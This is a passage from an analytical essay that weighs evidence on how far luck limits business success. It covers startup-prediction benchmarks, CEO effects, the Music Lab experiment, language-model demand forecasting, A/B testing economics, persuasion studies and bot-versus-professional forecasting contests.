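DeepSeek-V3 had the best ratio, but it picked only about 40 founders out of 9,000 and missed 97 per cent of the successes. GPT-4o had the best overall score on the researchers' measure, which gives extra weight to avoiding bad picks, but about seven in ten of its picks failed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models outperform human experts, but they urge caution in extrapolating from a success rate of 9 per cent to one of 1.9 per cent.

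The change in success rate may inflate the models' results less than the choice of companies in the dataset does. If GPT-4o recognised successes and raised false alarms at the same rates in a population where 1.9 per cent succeed, about 7 per cent of its picks would succeed, which is still better than the top-tier firms. A company that raised $60 million and then sold for $100 million seems to fit the definition of neither success nor failure, so the models mostly had to separate large successes from clear failures. They may also have had some hindsight. Their training data ran past 2018, so they could have drawn on information about which industries had done well even when they could not identify the founder.

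A smaller problem was that models could recognise the founders themselves. One model without web access recognised 17.2 per cent of 300 successful founders from their original profiles and 1.3 per cent after the profiles were anonymised. A model that could search the web still recognised 15.1 per cent.

*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) lists scores of 34.0 and 36.6 per cent for later entrants on the benchmark's combined measure, compared with 25.1 for GPT-4o. Ihlamur's own model, which uses 28 features of a founder's career, scored 28.1 on a test set of 4,500 founders. On a smaller set of 900, a single rule that predicted success for anyone who had already sold a company or taken one public scored 28.9. This reflects poorly on the more elaborate methods, although the 900 founders include only 81 successes, so the score could easily have been several points higher or lower.

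The rule cannot identify most successful founders, because 84 per cent of them had no such record. After more than 120 experiments, Ihlamur found almost nothing in their careers that distinguished them from founders who failed, and concluded that career data contain no more information about success. That conclusion is too strong, because the entrants who scored 34.0 and 36.6 used the same benchmark, and Ihlamur's methods probably explain part of the failure to find more.

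A stronger reason not to treat such a limit as irreducible error for the market as a whole is that the profiles leave out the product, the price, the rest of the team and the state of the market when the company started. An investor who knew only that a founder had studied engineering and spent six years at a bank would also have to guess. The benchmark supports premise 1 only to the extent that the missing facts would not have improved the predictions, and it cannot test whether they would have.

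### Founders who succeed twice

If success were entirely luck, a founder who had succeeded once would be no more likely than anyone else to succeed again. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2010) tested this using American companies with venture capital funding, counting a stock-market listing as success. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with roughly 20 per cent for first-time founders and for founders whose earlier company had failed.

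A simple calculation shows how large the differences between founders would have to be to produce this. Suppose each founder has a fixed chance p of success, which varies from person to person and averages 20 per cent. Among people who have succeeded once, the average chance of succeeding again is

E[p²] / E[p]

where E again stands for "average". For this to equal 30 per cent, the standard deviation of p has to be about 14 percentage points. A good founder might then have a 34 per cent chance and a poor one a 6 per cent chance. That is a big difference in ability, yet the good founder still fails two times out of three.

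The calculation attributes all of the repeat success to the founder, which is probably too generous. Gompers and colleagues found that successful founders were especially good at picking the right industry and year. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 per cent went public, compared with only 18 per cent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had timed the market well once also tended to beat others in the same industry with their next company. The researchers suggest that suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to someone with a record of success. If so, a lucky first success could make a second one more likely even without skill.

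The founders in VCBench show a steeper pattern. In Ihlamur's training data, 8.5 per cent of founders with no earlier sale or listing succeeded, compared with 22.8 per cent of those with one and 60 per cent of those with two. Judging by Ihlamur's other numbers, the last figure is based on only five founders, three of whom succeeded.

### How much the chief executive matters

Barak and Edelman doubt that talent for leadership can be measured like talent for chess, or that it carries over from one job to the next. Their example is Steve Jobs, who had great success at Apple but much less at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods there. A single case like this can't show how much of the result was due to the person and how much to the circumstances, so researchers have looked at thousands of company records to see how much of the variation in profits is associated with changes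 of chief executive.

The usual method gives chief executives credit for luck. Imagine a company whose profits over twenty years are pure chance, like a separate roll of dice each year, and which has four chief executives for five years each. Their average profits will differ, because some of them happened to get better rolls. The method counts these differences as an effect of the chief executive. If there are k chief executives over n years, the share of the variation it credits to them by mistake is about

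(k − 1) / n

which here is 3/20, or 15 per cent, even though none of the four made any difference.

In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014), Markus Fitza simulated company records in which chief executives had no influence. He found that chance could explain most of the effect on performance that earlier researchers had attributed to chief executives, leaving them around 5 per cent of the variation. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017). They used a different statistical model, which gives less weight to averages over only a few years, and concluded that chief executives matter considerably. Fitza replied the same year, maintaining that the effect is mostly chance.

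The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because even a small share of the variation can be worth a lot of money. Suppose returns on assets across companies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If chief executives account for 5 per cent of the variance, their effect has a standard deviation of √0.05 × 10, or about 2.2 points. At a company with $10 billion in assets, replacing an average chief executive with one who is one standard deviation better would raise annual profit by about $220 million. If chief executives accounted for four times as much of the variance, the gain would only double.

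Even $220 million a year would not make a company dominant unless it lasted. Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed studied how long a company must do well before luck becomes an implausible explanation (*How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?*, 2012). They ranked American companies by performance for each year from 1965 to 2008 and compared the real records with simulated ones in which companies moved between ranks at random but at realistic rates.

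Estimates of how many companies succeed by luck need realistic rates, because performance tends to carry over from one year to the next. Among 5,000 companies, almost certainly none would stay in the top fifth for ten years running if every year were a fresh draw. But if a company in the top fifth has a 70 per cent chance of staying there the next year, whoever runs it, about forty will manage ten years in a row by chance, and any of them could become the subject of a business book.

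Henderson and colleagues found more companies with lasting high performance than their simulations produced, so luck is not the whole explanation. They also found that many of the companies celebrated in popular studies of business success had records that luck could have produced. Even a record too good to be explained by luck need not come from good judgement. A company with a valuable patent, or the only quarry within a hundred miles, can stay near the top for decades under ordinary management.

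### An experiment with management

All of this evidence comes from observing companies, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues instead ran an experiment, described in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. They randomly chose which plants would get free help from a consulting firm. In those plants, consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers introduce up to 38 standard practices, such as recording every defect in the cloth, keeping an inventory of yarn and maintaining machines before they broke down. The control plants got only the diagnosis.

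Productivity in the plants that received the help rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. The study covered only seventeen firms, all in one industry and one region. But the effect was large, and luck is a poor explanation for it because the help was assigned at random. When some of the same researchers returned about eight years later for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still better managed than the control plants.

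These owners could have improved their factories considerably without predicting customers' behavior. They had not made the changes earlier mainly because they had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. This weakens the argument from luck, but it isn't evidence that a superior reasoner would have an advantage no one else could get, because the consultants were human, the practices were standard in factories elsewhere, and any rival could hire the same consultants. The experiment also didn't show how much a well-run factory could still improve.

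### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman address intelligence more directly when they point out that chief executives do not come from the top thousandth on Swedish army tests. They took the scores from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, used data on more than a million Swedish men. The army had measured the men's height at about 18 and tested them for cognitive ability and for traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 per cent on a combination of cognitive ability, the other traits and height.

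These figures fit the earlier objection that boards want several qualities at once. Suppose they weigh three unrelated traits equally, and choose someone who is z standard deviations above average on the combination. On each single trait, that person will on average be only

z / √3

standard deviations above the mean. A person at the edge of the top 5 per cent on the combination has z = 1.64, so the expected score on each trait is 0.95, which is at the edge of the top 17 per cent. The close match with the Swedish figures is partly a coincidence, since the real traits are correlated and nobody knows how boards weigh them. But the calculation shows that a trait can count for a full third of the decision while the people chosen are nowhere near the top thousandth on it.

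Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. They write that perhaps all companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, but that, given how much chief executives earn, it is not very plausible that boards would keep passing them over. This is a fair point about people, because a board that wants more intelligence has to find it in somebody who also has the other qualities the job requires, and such people are scarce at any salary. With AI, the board could get these qualities separately, using a machine for the analysis and a charming human to deal with investors. This would look much like the human-led firm in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, though the human might do little of the leading.

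The other objection is that differences among people are weak evidence about a reasoner far outside the human range. The share of variation in results that comes from skill depends on how much the competitors differ in skill, as well as on how useful skill is. Suppose that, in the earlier model of skill plus luck, skill has a standard deviation of 1 across all competitors and luck has one of 3. Skill then accounts for only 10 per cent of the variation in results, but a newcomer with the lead of 10 from the earlier table would still beat an ordinary rival almost every time.

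This does not show that such a lead is possible in business. Each extra unit of intelligence might be worth less than the one before, or customers' trust might limit what any amount of intelligence can achieve. The Swedish data neither rule out these possibilities nor support them beyond the human range. Research on chief executives has the same problem, since boards only hire people they already consider good enough for the job.

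### How far premise 1 holds

The evidence for premise 1 is good when forecasters have to predict whether a single new company will succeed from only a plan, a paragraph or a career history. Judges, mentors, investors and language models are all often wrong then, especially when the product depends on taste. Even founders who have succeeded before usually fail the next time. This weakens the case that a superior reasoner could start one company and be sure of success.

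The evidence is much weaker for the claim that no competitor could foresee these outcomes. Researchers have measured how badly particular people and programs predict business success, usually with most of the relevant facts missing, but nobody has measured how much error would remain for the best possible predictor. For established companies, the Indian experiment suggests that owners control a substantial part of performance. Luck seems to play a large part in what happens to any one company, but we don't know how much of what now looks like luck a better-informed or more capable competitor could predict.

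## Predicting what customers want, and testing instead

Experts regularly fail to predict hit songs, even though hits sell many times more copies than average songs, which suggests that they are much better. The argument from luck relies heavily on failures like this, because customers' tastes seem the hardest part of business to predict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts investigated the puzzle in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same music market several times.

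### The same songs in eight worlds

The experiment, known as Music Lab, took place on a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. After listening to a song, visitors rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of two groups. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the social influence group also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the social influence group into eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world.

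Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, people in the social influence group saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the download counts harder to ignore.

Since people in the independent group could not copy anyone, a song's share of the downloads there is a reasonable measure of its quality. In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did in the independent group. Different songs became popular in different worlds. In a passage quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *its complicated*, Watts describes a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Success was more unequal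 and less predictable when the most popular songs were at the top of the page.

This is luck in the strict sense, because the worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of visitors. Even a producer who had studied both perfectly could not have predicted which songs would win in a particular world. But a producer who could recognise the best few songs would have done well in most worlds.

Salganik and colleagues expected copying to matter even more in real cultural markets, which have advertising, reviews and recommendations from friends. But their visitors chose among free songs by bands they had never heard of, with little information except the download counts. Copying probably matters less when a family buys milk, or when a hospital tests three scanners before ordering one.

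### Why knowing everyone's taste is not enough

A simple model shows how copying makes demand unpredictable. Suppose two songs are equally good and 10,000 people each download one of them. If everyone chooses independently, as if by tossing a coin, each song will almost certainly get between 49 and 51 per cent of the downloads. A forecaster who knows people's tastes can predict this result very accurately.

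Now suppose that people copy each other. Each of the two songs starts with one download, and each new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. If a song has three of the first four downloads, the next visitor has a 75 per cent chance of picking it. A song's final share is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The forecaster knows that everyone likes both songs equally but still cannot predict which will win, or by how much. To do better, the forecaster would have to know who will arrive first and what they will choose.

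Early choices are hard to foresee, but they soon make the final result much easier to predict. If 60 of the first 100 visitors choose one song, its final share will probably be within ten percentage points of 60 per cent.

Cheng (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, found that the more of a Facebook photo's early shares a forecaster could observe, the easier it became to predict how much further the photo would spread. A company can use this by releasing twenty songs cheaply and then promoting the three that catch on, without having to pick those three in advance.

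### How well anyone can predict what spreads

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict a post's popularity before it had any early results. They collected 852 million Twitter posts containing links from February 2015, trained models on the first three weeks, and predicted how often people would share each post from the last week. They measured success by how much of the variation in sharing a model explained, which is 0 per cent for a model that always guesses the average and 100 per cent for a perfect one.

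Information about the content, such as its topic and the website it came from, explained less than 5 per cent of the variation. Simple facts about the person posting, such as their number of followers, explained almost 20 per cent. Adding the person's past success at getting posts shared raised this to 42 per cent, or 48 per cent for the posts with the most complete information. Earlier attempts had reached about 34 per cent, so this was an improvement, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

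Past success alone gave predictions almost as good as those from all the information combined. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is luck. The evidence is suggestive, but their models did not use the text of the posts. Knowing only that a link leads to a comedy website isn't enough to tell a good joke from a bad one. The models did include how often people had shared earlier posts with the same link, which ought to reflect how good the joke was, but this did not help much either.

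They also simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge of each post's appeal. With that knowledge, forecasts could be much better than any achieved on real data, but small errors in judging a post's appeal made them considerably worse, as did variation in appeal between posts.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose each person who shares a post causes an average of μ other people to share it, where μ is less than 1 and the number varies at random (following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution). Counting the original post, the total then has

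average = 1 / (1 − μ)

standard deviation = √(μ / (1 − μ)³)

If μ is 0.5, the average total and the standard deviation are both 2. If μ is 0.9, the average is 10 but the standard deviation is 30, so even someone who knows μ exactly will often be far off. A forecaster who mistakes 0.9 for 0.95 will expect a total of 20 instead of 10. The posts with the most potential are the hardest to forecast, much as the best songs in Music Lab had the most unpredictable market shares.

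Knowing that a post's spread depends on who posts it may be more useful to a business than knowing how accurate predictions can get. A shoe company cannot know which of its advertisements people will pass on, but it can pay someone whose posts usually spread.

### Language models that predict demand

Several recent studies have tested whether language models can predict demand, though some compare the models with people's actual behaviour and not with human forecasters.

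*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well language models and people could predict fundraising on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that companies have yet to make. The study used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in late October 2025 and had started after the models' training data ended, so nobody could have looked up the results. Forecasters saw descriptions of about 500 words, without the project's name or the amount raised so far. The models compared every possible pair of projects and picked the one they expected to raise more. Each of 346 managers did the same for three pairs, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects.

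The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 67 per cent for the best investor in the detailed results (roughly 60 in the paper's introduction). A combination of that investor's ranking and Gemini's was less accurate than Gemini's alone. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain its larger lead over the managers.

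The managers did much better by another measure. Their five favourite projects raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful ones, about the same as the leading models' favourites, while the best investor's five raised only 50 per cent. Individual projects raised between $10 and almost $482,000. By the researchers' figures, the biggest project accounted for about 41 per cent of the money raised by the top five, so a forecaster's result depended heavily on whether they picked it. An investor choosing five projects would have gained little by replacing the crowd of managers with a model.

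Even so, this is good evidence against premise 2 for this kind of task. Kickstarter shows visitors how much others have pledged, so copying could have made the results unpredictable, as it did in Music Lab. The best models still ranked the projects far better than the managers did, so some of the managers' errors were avoidable. When Csaszar and colleagues tested the models on 26 more projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, but the GPT-5 models and Gemini again did well.

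Models are much worse at predicting the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and sees which version does better. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave Gemini 3 Flash screenshots from 330 real tests and asked it to pick each winner. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, so the negative result is more credible than a positive one would have been.

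Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because the new version had won 76 per cent of the tests in the collection, and anyone could score 76 per cent by always choosing it. Dooskin instead used a measure called Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The model scored 0.14 on all the tests. It scored 0.11 on those with statistically significant results, too low to rule out guessing. A more expensive model did no better. When the system predicted only the half of the tests on which it was most confident, it scored 0.31 on the significant results, but in a follow-up with a stricter confidence rule and only 33 predictions it scored −0.10.

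Human experts did no better. Fifteen people who had run such tests for at least two years predicted the results of 50 tests, half of which the new version had won, and were right 48.5 per cent of the time. They agreed with one another (κ = 0.53) far more than with the results, which suggests that they shared mistaken ideas about what works. Dooskin also describes a survey by Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, in which more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests. They averaged 2.3 correct predictions, about what they would get by guessing if each test had three possible answers, and nobody won the prize for getting six right.

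One likely reason for the difference between the two tasks is that two Kickstarter projects can be entirely different products, such as a telescope and a robot lawnmower, while two versions of a page usually sell the same thing in slightly different ways. If so, a superior reasoner would have a larger edge in choosing what to sell than in choosing how to lay out the page that sells it. The size of an effect can also be hard to predict. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) found that raw model outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on real readers in headline tests from the news site Upworthy. Adjusting the outputs with data from real readers closed the gap.

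### Predicting surveys and shopping habits

Before making a product, companies often ask people whether they would buy it. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, had language models answer 57 such surveys about personal care products, which 9,300 people had already answered. When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the models nearly always gave a 3. They did better when they wrote a sentence about whether they would buy the product, which the researchers then converted into a rating by comparing it with standard sentences.

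The human baseline here uses half of the people in each survey to predict the average ratings of the other half, which is imperfect because each half is a limited sample. The models achieved 90 per cent of the correlation that this baseline achieved. But one of the models achieved only 50 per cent when the researchers did not give it the age, income and other characteristics of the person it was imitating. These are also predictions of what people say, and people often say they will buy things they then do not buy.

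Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, gave models the real purchase records of American households and had them shop in a simulated store using pictures of the shelves. On average, a type of product in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1 per cent of the household's later shopping trips. For a basket copied from one of the household's earlier trips, the figure was 28.8 per cent. With such good records, a model had almost no advantage over assuming that people would keep buying what they usually buy.

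The models were more useful when records were missing. In Taiwanese data, customers who lived far from the store bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby. Models with no prior exposure to these data, given only each customer's age and area of residence, produced a ratio of 1.30. A retailer entering a new country could use such estimates. But it would need to check the models for odd biases, because Kim and colleagues also found that some had a strong tendency to choose whichever product was labeled "A".

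A retailer also has to decide how much stock to hold, which depends on the range of possible demand as well as the average. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) compared simulated customers, after a statistical correction, with a simple statistical model. The simulated customers reduced the average error by only about 5 per cent, but they reduced the error on a score covering the whole predicted range by about 21 per cent.

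*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to predict ownership of products that have no sales history. It uses ratings of qualities such as usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment to predict what share of people owned each of 65 technologies. Predictions based on the public's 2022 ratings missed by an average of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.7's ratings and 14.4 for a prediction based only on the technology's age.

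The model's lead over people may come partly from hindsight, because it gave its ratings in 2026 and its training data could have included news of which products had caught on. Vartanova and colleagues also found that neither set of ratings predicted changes in ownership between 2022 and 2025 any better than assuming no change. A company deciding what to launch cares mostly about those changes.

### Trying many things

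A company that cannot predict which idea will work can often try several and keep the best. Large internet companies do this all the time, and most of their ideas fail. According to figures from Kohavi and colleagues that Dooskin cites, only 10 to 20 per cent of the changes that experts test at Google and Bing improve the main measure they target. At Microsoft, about a third help, a third make no difference and a third do harm. The companies can tolerate so many failures because they drop a bad change after the test instead of giving it to every customer.

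If each idea has a probability p of success, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Trials | At least one success, if 1 idea in 10 works | At least one success, if 2 ideas in 10 work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 21 | 89% | 99% |
| 44 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A company whose ideas usually fail can therefore be almost sure of finding one that works, provided it can afford 44 trials.

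The table also shows how much better judgement helps. Suppose a superior reasoner's ideas succeed twice as often as a rival's. With ten trials each, the superior reasoner has an 89 per cent chance of finding something that works, compared with 65 per cent for the rival. The rival can match the 89 per cent by running 21 trials. With 44 trials each, both will almost certainly succeed, and the advantage nearly disappears if they need only one success, such as a single design for a checkout page.

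Cheap trials can therefore protect ordinary competitors from a superior reasoner, as well as helping the superior reasoner get around the limits of prediction. But the superior reasoner keeps its advantage when every success adds to profit, as when an online shop improves thousands of product pages. With 44 trials each, the rival can expect 4.4 successes and the superior reasoner 8.8, and more trials will not change that ratio.

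Startups that run tests seem to do better. In *Experimentation and Start-Up Performance* (2022), Rembrand Koning, Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji followed about 35,000 young technology companies, relatively few of which adopted A/B testing tools. The adopters' performance, measured mainly by website visits, improved by 30 to 100 per cent after a year. They also launched more products and gave up sooner on failing ones.

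The companies chose whether to adopt the tools, so some of this improvement may have come from whatever led them to do so, such as a new manager or expected growth. But the result fits the evidence on picking startups, where judges' scores were of little use. A founder who cannot tell from a plan whether customers will want a product may find out fairly quickly by offering it to some of them.

### What trials cost

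Each trial uses up time and customers. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people who must see each version of a page is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is now the share of visitors who buy and d is the smallest improvement worth detecting. If 5 per cent of visitors buy, and a shop wants to detect a rise to 5.25 per cent, it needs about 122,000 visitors for each version. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would have to wait eight months. A marketplace with a million would have enough in six hours, though it would probably run the test for a week because people shop differently at weekends. A superior reasoner with few customers could easily learn more slowly than a large and mediocre rival.

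Some apparent successes will also be false alarms. Suppose one idea in ten works, a test detects 80 per cent of those that do, and 2.5 per cent of useless ideas look good by chance. If a company tests 1,000 ideas, 80 that work and about 22 that do not will appear to succeed, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes will be useless. Better judgement about which ideas to test reduces this problem as well.

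Simulated customers may make trials cheaper without replacing them. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) discusses methods that combine a model's predictions with a smaller sample of real people. In the ideal case, where simulated answers cost almost nothing and have a correlation of r with real ones, the number of people a company needs falls by a fraction r². If r is 0.5, it needs a quarter fewer people. That is a useful saving, but the small shop would still have to wait six months.

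Other trials are slow or expensive by nature. A week-long test might show that a higher price increases profit, but not that customers will resent it and leave next year. Nobody can build ten chip factories to see which does best. Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term strategy is strongest for decisions like these.

The arithmetic also depends on ideas failing independently. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody wants a company's smart umbrella in any form, and that otherwise each design has a 20 per cent chance of success. Each design still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But testing ten designs now gives only a 45 per cent chance of at least one success, down from 65 per cent, and no number of designs can raise it above 50 per cent. The company would do better to test one umbrella and nine unrelated products.

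Ideas from the same source are especially likely to fail together. Two of the models Dooskin tested agreed with each other (κ = 0.74) much more than either agreed with the real results (about 0.2). A company that gets a thousand ideas from one AI system may have far fewer than a thousand independent chances of success. A better reasoner could help by noticing what the failures have in common and trying something different.

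A successful trial may not give a company a lasting lead if rivals can see the change and copy it. For example, if a hotel website began showing the full price at the start, other sites could do the same. Improvements that outsiders cannot see, such as a better way of deciding which warehouse should hold which goods, are likely to give a longer lead.

### Persuading customers

A company can also try to change what customers want. There is now good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI has little room to outperform people at persuasion, although they were writing about persuading people to act against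 their own interest, and giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interest.

Persuasion depends heavily on people's willingness to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved opinions by 21 points.

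Donations resemble sales more closely than opinions do, because people give up real money. But a charity's canvasser needs only one decision from the donor, who rarely finds out exactly what the money achieved. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner soon learns whether it works, and can return it or warn others. Shoppers can also compare prices and hear from rival sellers, who may have equally persuasive AI. A company also has to get customers into a conversation first, which is difficult for products like toothpaste. The results probably transfer best to expensive products that people already discuss with a salesperson, such as insurance or business software.

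Direct evidence on selling is weaker. In *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), the best models scored higher in Chinese-language tests than a group of salespeople with at least a year's experience. But the customers were also language models, and one of the two was noticeably easier to persuade than the other. Real customers might be harder to persuade than either.

A company can also influence customers by making a product look popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, researchers showed some visitors reversed download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. A seller that promoted weak products this way might gain market share but shrink the market.

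## Whether better reasoners forecast better

Premise 2 of the argument from luck is that capable people with ordinary tools already foresee most of what anyone could foresee. The studies of demand gave mixed results on this premise. Forecasting contests test it more directly, because skilled people and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. But few of the questions are ones a company would ask, so it also matters how well the results carry over to business.

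### A prediction and a reply

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think trained people are already close to the irreducible error. They admit that the prediction is not quite precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the events they call 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent happen. If an AI system beat people only by being better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor might not count this against their view, even though an insurance company would still want the better forecasts.

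Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied that people would have placed the limit of forecasting accuracy too low several times before. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the limit. Then Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group who were more accurate than the previous best. The limit would have seemed to be a single superforecaster by 2010 and a team of them by 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor place it at teams with simple automated tools, which Alexander and his colleagues treat as one more step in the series.

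This history is good evidence that people are bad at recognising limits, but weaker evidence that much room for improvement remains, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Alexander and colleagues concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives protein structure as a case in which humans had not reached the highest possible accuracy. It reports that predictions had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. But a protein's shape depends mostly on its chemical sequence, which the predictor can see in full. An election depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so election forecasts could easily have much more error that no forecaster can remove.

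### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a governing party a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. If the party wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it loses, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. If 70 per cent is the best estimate anyone could have made from the available information, the forecaster will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, over many such elections. No one can expect to do better than that, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

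Someone who said 80 per cent in the same elections would average 0.22. In general, if the best available probability is q, the average score splits into irreducible error and the forecaster's own mistakes, as the bakers' error did:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A mistake of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to a Brier score on average, so small gaps between scores can reflect large differences in judgement. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.096 on the benchmark ForecastBench, and the general public scored about 0.121. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been the best possible, the public's would typically have been wrong by the square root of the 0.025 gap, or about 16 percentage points. But nobody can observe the best possible probabilities, so we cannot tell from a score of 0.096 how much of the superforecasters' error a better forecaster could remove.

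The forecasting platform Metaculus compares two teams with a different measure, the head-to-head score:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60 per cent and the professionals 66 per cent, the score is −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

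### Bots against professionals

Many early claims that language models had matched superforecasters came from tests on events that had already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts such tests because information about the outcome can leak to the model. Metaculus asks only about future events in its own contests. The bots in these contests are programs that typically search for news, pass it to one or more language models and submit a probability. The professionals are people with excellent records on the platform.

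Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest held in early 2026. The 173 bots faced 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions. They had three days per question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot selected. It then combined each team's forecasts for a question into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

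The table gives the results since 2024. The summer score is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the approximate range in the last row is calculated from the p-value reported there.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
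| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, and a score of −0.26 would mean 0.3 per cent more. The p-value for summer was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 94 per cent of the time. The contest therefore gives no real evidence that the professionals were better, though either team could still have a true lead of several points.

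The professionals still did better as individuals. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Beating all 274 bots is a strong result, because with so many competing there were plenty of chances for one to finish first by luck.

Bots scored much better in teams. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while the team of ten scored −1.25. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

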